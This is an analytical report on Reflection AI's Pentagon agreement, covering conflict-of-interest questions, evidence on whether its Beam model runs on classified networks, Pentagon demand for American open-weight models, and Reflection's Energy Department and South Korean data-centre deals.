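Trump Jr.'s connection to the deal is not necessarily illegal. The main federal conflict-of-interest law covers the finances of an official and the official's spouse or minor children, but not an adult son's investments. The president is also exempt from it. Under a separate ethics rule, officials are supposed to step aside from some decisions where a personal or business relationship could make them look biased. That rule could apply if someone who worked on the Reflection agreement had such a relationship with Trump Jr. or 1789.

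To show that the connection influenced the award, investigators would need evidence of what people did. In Vulcan's case, Raskin cites a ProPublica investigation that found White House adviser Peter Navarro initiated the loan request and Pentagon staff worked late to meet White House demands. Vulcan and Pentagon officials have denied that Trump Jr. was involved, and the reporting concerns pressure from the White House, not from him. No comparable evidence about Reflection has become public.

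The timing of investments and contracts doesn't prove much, because any firm that invests heavily in defence technology will own stakes in companies that win contracts. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) counts more than $6 billion in active or promised contracts for defence companies after the president's sons invested in them. But Anduril, one of the largest, had held government contracts since 2019. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, won one of the contracts mentioned in the senators' January letter five months before 1789 invested in it.

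1789 may also be good at predicting what the administration will want. The January letter quotes Trump Jr. saying that the firm understands the administration's plans because "we helped craft some of that messaging". With that knowledge, 1789 could have invested in an American rival to DeepSeek without contacting the Pentagon about it. Whether an investor should have that advantage is a separate question from whether 1789 influenced the award.

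Influence could also work without anyone asking for a favour. An official who knows that the president's son has a stake in a company may prefer not to turn it down. The August letter quotes an expert who says officials could reasonably believe that acting against the family's financial interests is "a dangerous thing". Such influence would be very hard to prove, since it would leave no calls or messages. The best evidence would be the Pentagon's reasons for choosing Reflection and its assessments of the companies it passed over.

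On the present evidence, the Pentagon most likely chose Reflection AI because it wanted an open-weight supplier and had little to lose by adding one more company. These reasons don't rule out a political advantage, especially since nobody outside the Pentagon knows which other companies it considered.

Congress may learn more in 2027. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Raskin is due to chair the Judiciary Committee, which will let him subpoena records. But on 20 November, President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Raskin calls the order "blatantly unlawful". If he writes to Reflection, the company may have to decide whether the order applies to it.

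## Have Reflection's models been used on classified networks?

There is no public evidence that they have. As of early December 2026, neither the Pentagon, Reflection nor any contractor seems to have said that anyone has installed, tested or paid for a Reflection model at IL6 or IL7. A secret installation is possible, but a Reflection model is unlikely to have been used for much classified work, because the company published its first model in mid-October, and by then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other suppliers' models.

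The War Department's May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy" their systems at both levels, but does not claim that any models were already in place. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation or some were still on a fast track towards it. Reflection almost certainly lacked full authorisation, because it had no finished model to approve.

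When Reflection announced Beam in October, it pitched the model to businesses, the public sector and developers but didn't mention classified use. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, describes the Pentagon agreement as a partnership to supply models, which doesn't mean the company had supplied any.

### From the May agreement to Beam's release

| Month in 2026 | Reflection | Public Reflection model | Pentagon and other suppliers |
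|---|---|---|---|
| May | Joins the Pentagon's list on the 1st; Department of Energy agreement reported on the 22nd | None | Eight companies on the list, some still finalising contracts |
| June | Computing contract with SpaceX | None | Pentagon reported to be testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models to replace Claude |
| July | Computing contract with Nebius; Antonoglou repeats that a model will come "later this year" | None | ChatGPT misses its expected date on GenAI.mil |
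| August | No release | None | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil on the 31st |
| September | No release | None | Michael says about 90% of classified work has left Anthropic's models |
| October | Announces Beam on the 5th | Beam, from the 16th | – |

Reflection was on the Pentagon's list for 24 weeks before anyone could download one of its models. Until then, outsiders had little idea when one would arrive. In August, FutureSearch put the most likely date around late January 2027, with a one-in-ten chance of a release by 15 October. Beam came out on 16 October. Unless Reflection told the Pentagon more in private, officials planning a classified system that summer could not count on having its model in 2026.

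No report since May has borne out eWeek's suggestion that the Pentagon might get private test versions.

### The models that replaced Claude

In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Military users accessed it through Palantir, whose Maven system combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff analyse it and choose targets. Replacing Claude therefore meant changing the model inside software already used for operations.

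Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by early June the Pentagon was testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three companies already had finished, widely used models.

Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of September. If the tests were still running in June, Maven probably switched in early summer. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than either. Vincent's account of his remarks does not mention Reflection or Nvidia, the other open-weight supplier on the May list.

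Michael had reason to make the move sound successful, since the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. He also didn't explain what the 90% measured. It could be a share of systems, users or requests, and those shares could differ widely. In May, some Pentagon staff had told Reuters that they still preferred Claude. Both accounts could be true, because the suppliers had released new versions since then, but nobody has published a comparison of the models on military tasks.

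His dates are more useful here than his verdict on the models. If the Pentagon kept to his timetable, it finished replacing Claude about two weeks before Reflection published Beam, so Reflection can't have supplied any of the replacements unless the Pentagon had a private version. If Reflection's models are used on classified networks, they will be used alongside ChatGPT and Grok, and Beam will have to offer something those two don't.

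### How long GenAI.mil took

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, but its additions are public, so they give some idea of how long the Pentagon takes to add a finished model. When the platform opened in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported OpenAI's June estimate of when ChatGPT would arrive. ChatGPT and Grok appeared on 31 August, almost nine months after the officials' promise.

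Press reports can describe a model as available well before most staff can use it. In February, Axios described ChatGPT and Grok as available on unclassified military systems, but GenAI.mil's users did not get them for another six months. Some offices may have had access by another route.

The platform's first version of ChatGPT offered only chat, file handling, shared projects and customised assistants, with more features to come later, Vincent reports. It was for paperwork in areas such as planning, policy and logistics. There is no sign that Reflection has joined the platform. Installing a model there would be easier than on a secret network, and outsiders could notice it much more easily.

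### The remaining steps

Now that Beam exists, the Pentagon could use it, but several things have to happen before it becomes part of an analyst's ordinary work.

The system that runs the model first needs security approval. The best available figures on how long this takes are in KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report. Newer AI suppliers told Reuters that the military had cut the time needed to bring them onto secret and top secret systems from 18 months or longer to less than three months. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, which fits the older figure. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the companies that followed, so approval may be faster partly because the Pentagon had done this before.

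The three-month figure comes from unnamed companies, and it isn't clear which parts of the process it covers. ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that it is a best case. Three months from the release of Beam's weights would be mid-January 2027. Only seven weeks had passed by early December, so a lack of news about Beam would be expected even if the work were going well. The work could go faster if engineers prepared the servers and paperwork before October, but they could not have tested the finished model by then.

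Reflection has no classified cloud, so Beam would also need space in a cleared cloud, such as Microsoft's or Amazon's, or on the Pentagon's servers. Specialist companies can do much of the hosting work. Fortune (2026) describes smaller firms that let government staff use commercial models without exposing confidential data. One of them, Ask Sage, serves thousands of Pentagon teams, and its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, put the market at about $2 billion. Reflection could reach classified users through such a firm, much as Anthropic did through Palantir.

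Integration determines how useful the model is. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the missing connections more than the models. GenAI.mil had no API, so other software couldn't use it, and it didn't work inside an email inbox. A model will save much less time if analysts have to copy text into it by hand than if it is connected to the files and messages they already use. Someone would have to build those connections for Beam inside the classified network.

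People also have to want to use Beam and know how to. Kahn said training was the next step if the May agreements were to have "any real effect at scale", because users tend to trust automated answers too readily. She thought access to several models would help, since people who compare the models' answers learn that each model makes different mistakes. That is a decent reason to add Beam even if it is weaker than its rivals.

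The Pentagon's figures suggest that access can spread much faster than regular use. In its first five months, GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users, who wrote "tens of millions" of prompts. Even 90 million prompts would be only about 69 per person, or one every two days. Some people surely used it constantly, so many others barely used it.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. No sum is known for Reflection, but that is weaker evidence against use of its models than it would be for a closed model. Beam's weights are free, so a military office could pay a cloud company or contractor for the servers, cloud space and engineers needed to run it, and never pay Reflection anything.

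### What secrecy could hide

Suppliers can sometimes say publicly that their models are on classified networks. Anthropic announced in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using its models. Los Alamos also announced that it was running o3 on a classified network. The military is usually more secretive about how it uses a model than about having one.

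Reflection has to raise more money and wants to sell to other governments, and a similar announcement of a working installation at the Pentagon would help with both. Its silence is therefore some evidence that no large installation exists, though the Pentagon could have asked it not to announce one.

A small trial would be much easier to miss. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban on the company. Neither side had announced this use.

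Because Beam's weights are public, a military office or contractor could also have installed the model since 16 October without Reflection finding out. The company could truthfully say it had not deployed Beam on a classified network even if someone was using it there.

In her July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) asked how the Pentagon chooses a model for a particular job and what tests it runs to compare models from different suppliers. A full answer would show whether Reflection was part of those comparisons, and might settle whether its models have been used on classified networks. Hegseth doesn't seem to have replied.

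Contract records may take even longer to appear. The government leaves classified contracts out of its public spending database, and the Pentagon's unclassified contracts generally appear there only after 90 days. If the Pentagon had signed an unclassified contract for Beam on the day the weights came out, the public would probably not see it until mid-January 2027.

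## Does the choice show that the Pentagon wants American open-weight models?

The choice is only weak evidence that the Pentagon wants American open-weight models. One senior official has publicly described open source as a new effort at the Pentagon, and a ban on Chinese models means that any open-weight model it uses should come from outside China. But the Pentagon might also have signed Reflection because it wanted more suppliers, or companies that would accept its terms. Most of the evidence is what officials have said and written, since there is no public sign that anyone has used a Reflection model on a classified network.

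### Michael's remark

Emil Michael, the official in charge of the agreements, gave the most direct evidence in a CNBC interview on the day of the announcement. Breaking Defense quotes him listing the kinds of company he had signed: "both open source, which is a new effort here at the department," and then the proprietary and infrastructure companies. He had no obvious need to mention open source.

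However, he mentioned open source only as one kind of supplier that would add variety. He said the Pentagon had made the agreements because it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and because that partner, meaning Anthropic, hadn't wanted to work with the Pentagon in the way the Pentagon wanted. He ended by saying that the aim was "diversity of supply". He didn't say what the Pentagon hoped to do with the weights.

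It's also unclear what was "new" about the effort. The armed forces had already shown interest in OpenAI's open-weight models in 2025, so he may have meant new on classified networks. The War Department's release from the same day doesn't mention open-source or open-weight models, only a "diverse suite of AI capabilities" from American companies. If officials had wanted to announce a turn towards open models, they would probably have done so there.

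### The White House plan and the Pentagon strategy

The White House has clearly supported open models since 23 July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, includes a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The White House argues there that many businesses and governments "have sensitive data that they cannot send to closed model vendors". It also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, and that the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values".

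The practical reason to prefer open-weight models is weaker for the Pentagon than for a hospital or a bank. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's closed o3 model on its own classified network, so a government customer with enough bargaining power can use a closed model without sending its data to the developer.

The White House's 2025 plan was a real change in federal policy. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* notes that President Biden's executive order on AI barely covered open models, apart from a testing rule for very large models. But the actions the 2025 plan recommended are modest. They include a better market for rented computing power, more resources for academic researchers, and meetings to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The plan assigned none of these actions to the Pentagon. Its separate section on the Defense Department covers staff skills, a virtual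 proving ground for AI, the automation of routine work and priority access to computing in an emergency, but doesn't mention open models.

The published text of the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy never mentions open-source or open-weight models (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth also used this memorandum, dated 9 January 2026, to order "any lawful use" clauses. Two of its terms could be mistaken for references to open models. "Open Arsenal" is a project to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and "Modular Open Architectures" are systems built so that other companies can replace the parts. The strategy also has classified annexes, which may discuss open models.

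Some of Hegseth's instructions would still favour open weights. He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An open-weight model under a permissive licence, like Beam's, meets that condition without negotiation. He also promised more computing power "from datacenters to the edge". OpenAI's agreement keeps its models off edge devices, so the Pentagon has a reason to look for other models to run in vehicles and drones, but Beam is too large for most of these devices.

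Other instructions favour closed models. Hegseth wanted the military to have "the latest and greatest AI models" within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. Open weights can help meet the deadline because engineers can start work as soon as the developer publishes them, but the most capable American models are closed. The 30 days for Beam ended on 15 November with no announcement that the Pentagon had installed it. This is weak evidence about Beam in particular, since ChatGPT took almost nine months to reach the Pentagon's unclassified platform after officials first promised it.

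The strategy is much clearer that the Pentagon wants competition. Hegseth told programme managers to make AI systems open enough for another company to work on them "without prime contractor support". He wanted to be able to replace suppliers easily, whether or not they published their weights.

### Nvidia and Nemotron

If Nvidia's May agreement covers its Nemotron models, the Pentagon signed two suppliers of open-weight models at once, which would be stronger evidence of a policy than signing Reflection alone. eWeek groups Nvidia with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as a source of models, and puts Amazon and Microsoft under infrastructure. That is plausible, because customers normally get Nvidia's chips inside other companies' servers and data centres, and the Pentagon would not need a separate agreement with Nvidia to use them that way. But there doesn't seem to be any official confirmation that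 the agreement covers Nemotron.

There is better evidence that companies expect government demand for Nemotron on secure networks. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announces a Palantir product that brings Nemotron models into air-gapped environments for American agencies. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Open weights have a real advantage for this use, and Palantir, which makes the Maven system, already has military customers.

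Still, the announcement comes from a supplier and names no agency that has installed the product. Most of its examples are civilian, such as food safety and highway maintenance, and it doesn't mention the May agreements. It also makes Reflection look less necessary, because if Palantir can customise an American open-weight model for secure networks, the Pentagon can get one through a contractor it already relies on.

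### The limits on Chinese models

American open-weight models are harder to find than American closed ones because Chinese companies make the strongest open models. When Reflection announced Beam in October, Forlini wrote that China was dominating the competition with popular models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.

Chinese models also lead in use. Telecomlive's *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns* reports that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax dominate worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many models. The warning came from *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission thinks China's lead may reinforce itself, because the factories and logistics networks that adopt the models produce data for improving them.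 According to longform.social, the commission also called the American response uncoordinated.

The Pentagon can't fill the gap by downloading a Chinese model. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1532 of the fiscal year 2026 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets defence policy, prohibits Chinese and Russian AI systems and names DeepSeek. The wiki calls it the first federal statute to ban specific foreign AI products. Restrictions elsewhere are less consistent. In July, Slashdot carried a CNBC report that some government departments had banned Chinese models but that American companies could still use them.

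A military office that wants open weights has good reason to choose an American or allied model, even if a Chinese one scores better, because an air gap would not remove the risk of a hidden backdoor.

This helps explain Reflection's appeal. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) presents Beam as a new option for companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. But the ban creates a shortage only for customers that want open weights. If the Pentagon is content with closed American models, it can obey the ban without Reflection.

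### The House chairmen's report

Congress has said more about the shortage than the Pentagon has. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American phone carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The chairmen argue that AI models may be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

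Some companies already rely heavily on Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses them to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything.

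The chairmen conclude in the House Homeland Security Committee report that no American open-weight model can compete with Chinese models on both price and performance. They published the report five weeks after Reflection released Beam's weights. Either they thought Beam fell short, or they had settled on the finding before Beam came out.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, and a call for the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. The reason, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), is that Americans shouldn't have to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

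Reflection would gain from almost all of this, through public support for American open models and fewer Chinese competitors. But the report is weak evidence of what the Pentagon wanted in May. The chairmen speak for Congress, they were mainly concerned with businesses, and they published the report more than six months after the Pentagon chose Reflection. Price also matters less to the Pentagon than to a delivery company.

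Washington isn't united behind open models either. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang visited the capital on 28 July, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, to reassure lawmakers and administration officials who were worried about open models. The chairmen themselves write that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Publishing an equally capable American model would create much the same danger.

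### What the defence committees have asked

The House Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon, so its work on open weights is more relevant. In June 2026 Representative Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, proposed adding a request to the committee's report on the fiscal year 2027 defence authorization bill. It would direct the Pentagon to brief the committee by 15 March 2027 on its existing use of open-weight models, its plans to expand that use, and its views on the models' military relevance. According to the text, customers can run these models on their own premises, which "could make them suitable for use in secure settings".

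McCormick evidently saw potential in open weights. But when he made the proposal, a month after Michael had called open source a new effort, McCormick was still asking what the Pentagon used and what it planned. If the Pentagon had a developed policy on open weights by then, it wasn't well known.

The same package of amendments includes a proposal from Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, for department-wide guidance on identifying "covered" AI companies and removing their products from Pentagon systems. The proposal was probably meant to help enforce the ban on Chinese and Russian AI. It would narrow the choice of open-weight models but wouldn't require the Pentagon to use any.

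### The American alternatives

The Pentagon didn't need Reflection to get an American open-weight model, because several were already available in May. More have come out since.

| Open-weight models | Developer | Developer on the May list? | First available |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Yes | 2025 |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | Yes | Before May 2026 |
| Llama | Meta | No | Before May 2026 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | No | By October 2026 |
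| Muse Spark Open | Meta | No | October 2026 |
| Beam | Reflection | Yes | October 2026 |

On 1 May officials could have downloaded gpt-oss, Nemotron or Llama and started work the same day. Those models would have been the natural place to start if officials had needed open weights urgently, and they may have used them without announcing it. Marshall reports that by the time Beam was available, Meta had released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model so far.

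Besides providing its engineers' help, an agreement with Reflection could improve the chance that someone in America keeps publishing new open models. OpenAI makes its money mainly from closed models and could stop releasing open ones without much harm to its business, whereas Reflection's whole plan depends on them. Officials may therefore have been thinking about the models they would want in two or three years. That would be an interest in open weights, but nobody at the Pentagon has described it.

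### How much one selection can show

The more likely the Pentagon was to sign a company like Reflection anyway, the weaker the evidence that it wants open weights. Suppose someone thought in April that there was a 50% chance the Pentagon wanted open weights. Suppose also that it would sign a startup like Reflection 60% of the time if it wanted them, and 20% of the time if it only wanted more willing suppliers. The signing then raises the probability that it wanted open weights to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the 20% is really 40%, the probability rises only to 60%.

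These figures are invented, but the second is the one worth debating, and there are reasons to think it was fairly high. The Pentagon could easily add another company, and each signature helped isolate Anthropic. Reflection's political ties, if they mattered, could have helped it even if its models had been closed. A list of the companies the Pentagon turned down would help a lot in estimating this figure. If the list included several promising startups with closed models, Reflection's open weights would look much more important.

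Events since May give little support to the idea that open weights were a priority. The reported classified work uses ChatGPT and Grok, and Vincent's account of GenAI.mil lists only Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, all closed models. No payment to Reflection is known. That doesn't rule out heavy use, since DoorDash and Airbnb use open weights heavily without paying the developer. But heavy use still costs money for servers and staff, which should eventually appear in a budget, even if Reflection's name doesn't.

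The evidence for the other two motives is much stronger. Hegseth put both in writing in January, and Michael repeated both on television. The Pentagon broke with its main classified supplier over the supplier's terms, then defended that decision in two courts. Biddle reported that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which suggests that it wanted to remove limits in the model as well as in the contract.

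The motives can also support each other, since open weights give the Pentagon another kind of supplier, with little power to impose conditions later. Most likely, officials saw open weights as one useful way to avoid another dispute like the one with Anthropic and had not yet decided how much to rely on them.

### What would tell the motives apart

If the Pentagon wants open weights for their own sake, it should do things that only open weights allow, or at least make much easier. For example, it might fine-tune Beam on secret data without Reflection's involvement, put a small open model on a drone, or install Inkling or Muse Spark Open without an agreement with the developer. The clearest evidence would be a budget or tender that requires that the government hold the weights and be free to change them, because a company with a closed model would have to give up control of it or lose the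 work.

If the Pentagon mainly wants more suppliers, Beam will probably be one more option in a menu of models, unmodified and run by a contractor. The Pentagon would just as readily sign a new company with a good closed model, and would drop Beam once enough better models were available.

One test of the third motive is how the Pentagon treats a strong model that comes with conditions. If an American developer published excellent weights under a licence that banned domestic surveillance, the Pentagon might accept the licence for unrelated work if it mainly wanted open weights, but would probably refuse if it mainly wanted its own terms. Similarly, if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" and the Pentagon then lost interest in open source, that would suggest that the terms had mattered most.

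Clearer evidence may emerge in 2027. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal year 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones. If those guidelines gave credit for weights the government can keep and modify, they would show that the Pentagon prefers such models regardless of which company makes them. McCormick's briefing, if it goes ahead, would provide more direct evidence, because the Pentagon would have to tell the committee which open-weight models it already uses and what it wants them for.

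## What does "sovereign AI" mean in Reflection's government deals?

Two other Reflection deals help show whether the Pentagon's interest is part of wider government demand. One is with the US Department of Energy for the Genesis Mission, a research programme. The other is with Shinsegae, a South Korean retail group, for a data centre that the partners call a "sovereign AI factory".

Governments use "sovereign" loosely in these deals. The term could mean that a country makes its own model, runs someone else's on machines the state controls, or secures the right to change a model and keep it if the supplier fails or withdraws. A model can offer one of these without the others. The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win for global AI* (2026) gives the usual motives, which are to depend less on foreign platforms and to ensure that AI systems follow local rules, such as those on data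 privacy.

### Closed models and Beam compared

| | Closed American model, in the US | Beam, in the US | Closed American model, in an allied country | Beam, in an allied country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the country | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State can run it on its own machines | If the developer agrees | Yes | If the developer agrees and Washington doesn't object | Yes |
| State can change it, and keep it without the supplier | Only as far as the contract allows | Yes | Only as far as the contract allows | Yes |

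Los Alamos already runs a closed model on government machines, so Beam's advantage for the United States is the right to change a copy and keep it (last row).

That right is probably worth more to an ally. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Pete Hegseth could threaten to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The South Korean government has no such power over an American company, and Washington might one day restrict what the company can supply.

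However, a Chinese open-weight model would give South Korea the same rights in the last two rows, and the best Chinese models score higher than Beam. Reflection's particular offer to an ally is therefore an American model, with engineers and help getting chips.

### The Genesis Mission agreement

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, supercomputers and quantum computing. On 22 May 2026, three weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, Reflection said it would provide the base AI models for the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The laboratories will be able to customise the models for their own data, Axios reports, and Reflection will use the department's computers as Genesis projects adopt its models.

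That wording suggests the department will supply computers to run Reflection's models for the department's own research. It doesn't clearly commit the department to giving Reflection free computing to train its next model, which would be worth far more to a company with such large computing bills.

Hansen reports in MeriTalk, a government technology site, that the Genesis Mission covers 26 research challenges, including fusion energy, nuclear data and laboratories that AI can run with little human help. Open weights suit this work well because a laboratory could, for instance, fine-tune Beam on unpublished fusion experiments, keep the fine-tuned model on its own supercomputer, and study how the training had changed it.

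Misha Laskin made a much stronger claim to Axios: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." He compared it to doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart. His claim is true of research on the model itself, but a chemist who wants help with a calculation may not need to see the weights. The U.S. Department of Energy evidently sees uses for closed models too. In December 2025 it signed Genesis agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations to Advance the Genesis*. OpenAI said its agreement would help bring its most advanced models into real research environments.

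The department also said anything the 24 organisations produced for Genesis would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means it shouldn't depend on one company's technology. Reflection is probably one supplier among many, though it calls its role the "foundational intelligence layer" of the laboratories.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) then gave better evidence of demand for open weights when it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August. The initiative aims to produce open-weight models designed for science and release them to researchers and companies. The department wants to help make open models as well as use them, which goes well beyond anything the Pentagon has announced.

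On the initiative's website, the U.S. Department of Energy names Arcee AI, another American developer of open-weight models, as its first industry partner. One possible reason Reflection joined later is that it still had no public model when applications for the first round closed on 14 August, two months before Beam's weights came out.

### The South Korean data centre

Reflection and Shinsegae signed their agreement in San Francisco on 16 March 2026, about six weeks before the Pentagon's announcement. They plan to build a 250-megawatt data centre in South Korea and a "sovereign AI cloud" for Korean businesses and government agencies. According to their joint press release, *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (Reflection AI, 2026), Reflection is to provide Nvidia chips, models and engineering, while Shinsegae handles the land, building, power, permits and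 financing.

The partners have given the size in electrical power, but the number of chips can be roughly estimated from other Korean projects. *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)* (송, 2026) reports that Korean and foreign companies agreed in July to collaborate on about 5 gigawatts of AI data centres with about 2 million graphics chips. At that ratio, 250 megawatts would support about 100,000 chips, more than nine times as many as Reflection used for the largest stage of Beam's training.

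A government that only wanted to run Beam for itself would need far fewer chips. One eight-chip server can hold the model. Most of the planned centre only makes sense as a commercial cloud business. A Korean ministry could also download the weights and install them without Reflection or Shinsegae.

The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm to build Korea's largest AI* (2026) reflects how the partners presented the project in March. The project was large for its time. BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* compares it with a 60-megawatt AI centre planned by Samsung SDS, although the internet company Naver had a site that it planned to expand to 270 megawatts. The conglomerate GS Group has since started building a 1.2-gigawatt centre, nearly five times the size of Shinsegae's, breaking ground on 28 November, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data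 center investment into new export* (2026).

### Cost and progress

The cost is uncertain. Baxtel, a trade database of data centres, lists a cost of $6.8 billion, a site in Incheon and a 2028 opening. But in September, six months after the signing, Shinsegae said it was still choosing a site and setting up the joint venture for the project (Lee, 2026, *Shinsegae chairman joins US AI supply chain push in Washington*). Baxtel's figure may come from an early plan, so it is only a rough guide.

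If the $6.8 billion figure is about right, Shinsegae will need a lot of outside money. The data centre would cost about 9.8 trillion won at the exchange rate in 송's report, about 30 times the 322.5 billion won operating profit that E-mart, the group's supermarket business, made in 2025. Lenders and other investors could pay for much of it, but they would want to know who would rent the computers.

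Korean business reporters have raised similar doubts. BizHanKook's reporter thought in March that the project would depend on its site, power supply, permits and financing, none of which the partners had settled. 김 (2026), in *정용진의 '12조 베팅', AI·콘텐츠·호텔로…이마트 자금력이 시험대*, calls Shinsegae chairman Chung Yong-jin's planned expansion a "12 trillion won bet" on AI, entertainment and hotels, and sees E-mart's finances as its test.

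Shinsegae, Reflection's partner, is also a planned customer and apparently a part-owner. In April it said it would use Reflection's technology in its shops, for tasks such as choosing products and managing stock, and it halted talks with OpenAI, Digital Today reports. Its American venture capital arm has invested in Reflection, according to a Korean newspaper report with unnamed sources, relayed by 新浪财经's *韩国新世界集团投资贝索斯旗下AI初创公司Prometheus* (2026).

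Shinsegae was still pursuing the data centre on 4 December, according to 이데일리's *신세계, ‘아마존 창업자’ 베이조스 AI 기업에 투자…신사업 속도* (2026). The partners had planned to form the joint venture by the end of 2026, but they don't seem to have announced it or started building yet.

### What the two governments are doing

The American government has openly promoted the deal. The deal is part of a Commerce Department programme to export American AI as a complete package, from chips to models, and Shinsegae calls it the programme's first major case. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attended the signing and promised "active support", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI*. Lee reports that in September a senior State Department official praised the partnership at a Washington event where Laskin spoke and Chung was a guest.

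The Korean government's role is harder to establish. In their press release, the partners say both governments support the agreement, but they don't mention any Korean subsidy, land or order for computing. *서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자* (안, 2026) reports that in June the government promised help with power, water and land for large AI data centres planned by SK, GS and Naver. 송's account of the July agreements, which President Lee Jae Myung's office announced, doesn't mention Shinsegae either. SK Telecom got priority access to Nvidia's newest systems and plans to work with Anthropic on a gigawatt-scale data centre. South Korea is clearly not relying on Reflection for its AI supply.

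### What would still depend on the United States

Laskin said the project would give South Korea AI infrastructure it could "control, audit and evolve on its own terms". This is Reflection's answer to the worry that a country using American AI will depend on America, but it is only partly convincing.

South Korea could "evolve" Beam by fine-tuning it, but couldn't repeat the original training. Because the training data is private, Korean auditors also couldn't check how much Korean text the model was trained on.

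Control is more complicated because the partners plan to run the data centre jointly. A Korean agency using the cloud would be a customer of a private company with an American partner, rather than running the model itself. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Whether that covered a Korean agency's files would depend on how much access Reflection had to them, so the joint venture's contract will matter at least as much as the model's licence.

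The chips are also American. The Commerce Department promotes this project but also administers the export controls on advanced chips. It is unlikely to block an ally's project that its own secretary has endorsed, though a later administration might. If exports were blocked, the installed chips would keep working, but South Korea would struggle to replace them or add more. The risk is much lower for Beam's weights, which are already public.

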